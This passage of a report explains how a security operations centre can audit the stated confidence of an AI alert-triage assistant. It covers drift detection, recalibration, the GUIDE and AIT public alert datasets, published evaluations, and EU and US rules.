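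An audit should score attacks separately because benign alerts dominate any average. Freitas and Gharib say their system rarely mistakes a true positive for one of the other two grades, and give a figure of 2.4%. That is 220 of all 9,160 incidents in the test, but only 1,149 incidents were true positives, so the system misjudged 19% of the true positives. An audit should also report the false-alarm rate, since an assistant could get a perfect score on attacks by calling everything malicious.

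### Detecting drift and recalibrating

Calibration can deteriorate quickly as attacks, software and detection rules change, and CrowdStrike's automatic closures became less precise in the week after validation.

Changes in the alerts give the earliest warning because a SOC can measure them without labels. Microsoft monitors its ranking algorithm by tracking how often each incident feature appears, how many features the model has never seen, and which features contribute most to its scores. A sudden change in these measures is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the probabilities are wrong.

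To audit the assistant's stated confidence, the SOC needs to know which alerts were real attacks. Each month it can add up the probabilities the assistant gave for the reviewed alerts and compare the sum with the number of attacks found. If the probabilities add up to five and reviewers found 12 attacks, chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 180 months. But a SOC that checks ten alert types every month makes 120 comparisons a year. Investigating every result with a 5% probability of arising by chance would lead to about six false alarms a year, so the SOC needs a stricter limit, such as 0.5%.

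If only the base rate has changed, Elkan's formula is enough. Otherwise, the SOC has to refit the calibrator on newly reviewed alerts and suspend automatic closure for the affected types until the refit is done. The refit must use the sampling weights, because without them a calibrator trained on the 2,300 reviews above would learn from data in which 1.3% of alerts are attacks, when the rate among all closed alerts is about 0.23%.

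The SOC should then test the new calibrator on alerts that arrived after those in its training data. Ndichu and colleagues recommend using this chronological split for alert filters and reporting how their performance declines over time.

Even a system that is retrained often needs independent labels. Microsoft retrains its grading system every week on customers' past grades, and analysts can now see its recommendations. If they copy a wrong recommendation, the next version will learn the mistake and be scored as correct when it repeats it.

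### GUIDE and the AIT alert data

Researchers can practise parts of such an audit on two public datasets. Microsoft released GUIDE in 2024, and the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) released its alert data in 2023.

| | GUIDE | AIT alert data |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Real incidents at 6,100 organisations | Eight simulations of a company network |
| Size | 1 million incidents, 1.6 million alerts | 2,655,821 alerts |
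| Period | Two weeks | Four to six days per simulation |
| Labels | Customers' analysts graded each incident as a true, benign or false positive | Start and end times of each attack phase |

GUIDE is valuable for its variety, with alerts from 9,100 detection rules and models. But its labels record what analysts concluded, with no independent check, and it contains only incidents that they graded. To protect customers, Microsoft replaced names and addresses with random identifiers, so an assistant cannot investigate them as it would in a SOC. Microsoft also altered the timestamps slightly and did not split the training and test data by date, which makes GUIDE a poor test of drift.

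Freitas and colleagues added expert rankings of the 20 most urgent incidents at each of 499 organisations in GUIDE. These rankings don't establish which incidents were attacks, because a real attack can rank low if it does little harm. The researchers also describe GUIDE as a snapshot of an earlier generation of products.

The AIT data have a known attack schedule, but the networks are small. The catalogue entry *AIT Alert Data Set*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 9 to 27 machines per simulation, all running Ubuntu Linux. The Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Alert Data Set* reports between 45,544 and 634,246 alerts per simulation. Much of that variation comes from how intensively the simulated attacker scanned the network. All eight simulations follow the same basic attack plan, so there are far fewer independent tests than attack alerts.

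Better public data are scarce. Uetz and colleagues had to create or extend six of the eight datasets in their own study.

### Published audits and requirements

No public audit appears to compare a deployed triage assistant's stated confidence with independently checked outcomes. Microsoft has published the closest substitutes. Freitas and Gharib set their system to show a grade only when its estimated accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold met for 41% of incidents. They also report that 89% of customers' responses were positive, but a customer who confirms a recommendation may not have checked it. Blinded experts agreed with an average of 92.8% of the ranking algorithm's top-ten choices. This is strong evidence about how well the algorithm ranks urgency, but its score is not a probability of attack.

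Elastic publishes scores from 1 to 10 for language models, and its judges do not know which model produced which answer. Under its rules, a confident wrong answer scores lower than a hedged correct one, as it would under any measure of accuracy. To reward calibration, the rules would have to penalise a confident wrong answer more than a hedged wrong one.

Buying advice is also vague about accuracy records. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) summarises a guide that Prophet Security developed with former Gartner analysts. The guide tells buyers to ask whether an AI product gives reliable verdicts in their own environment, and to test whether it adapts when that environment changes. The summary mentions no requirement to record probabilities or review closed alerts.

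The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and to build in automatic logging. Under its recitals, however, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so most triage assistants probably fall outside the high-risk rules. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring AI systems in operation, but it is voluntary and sets no accuracy level for triage.

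A buyer who wants an audit will usually have to put it in the contract. The most useful terms would give the buyer the original probability for every alert, the right to sample closed alerts, and notice of any change to the model, prompt or calibrator.
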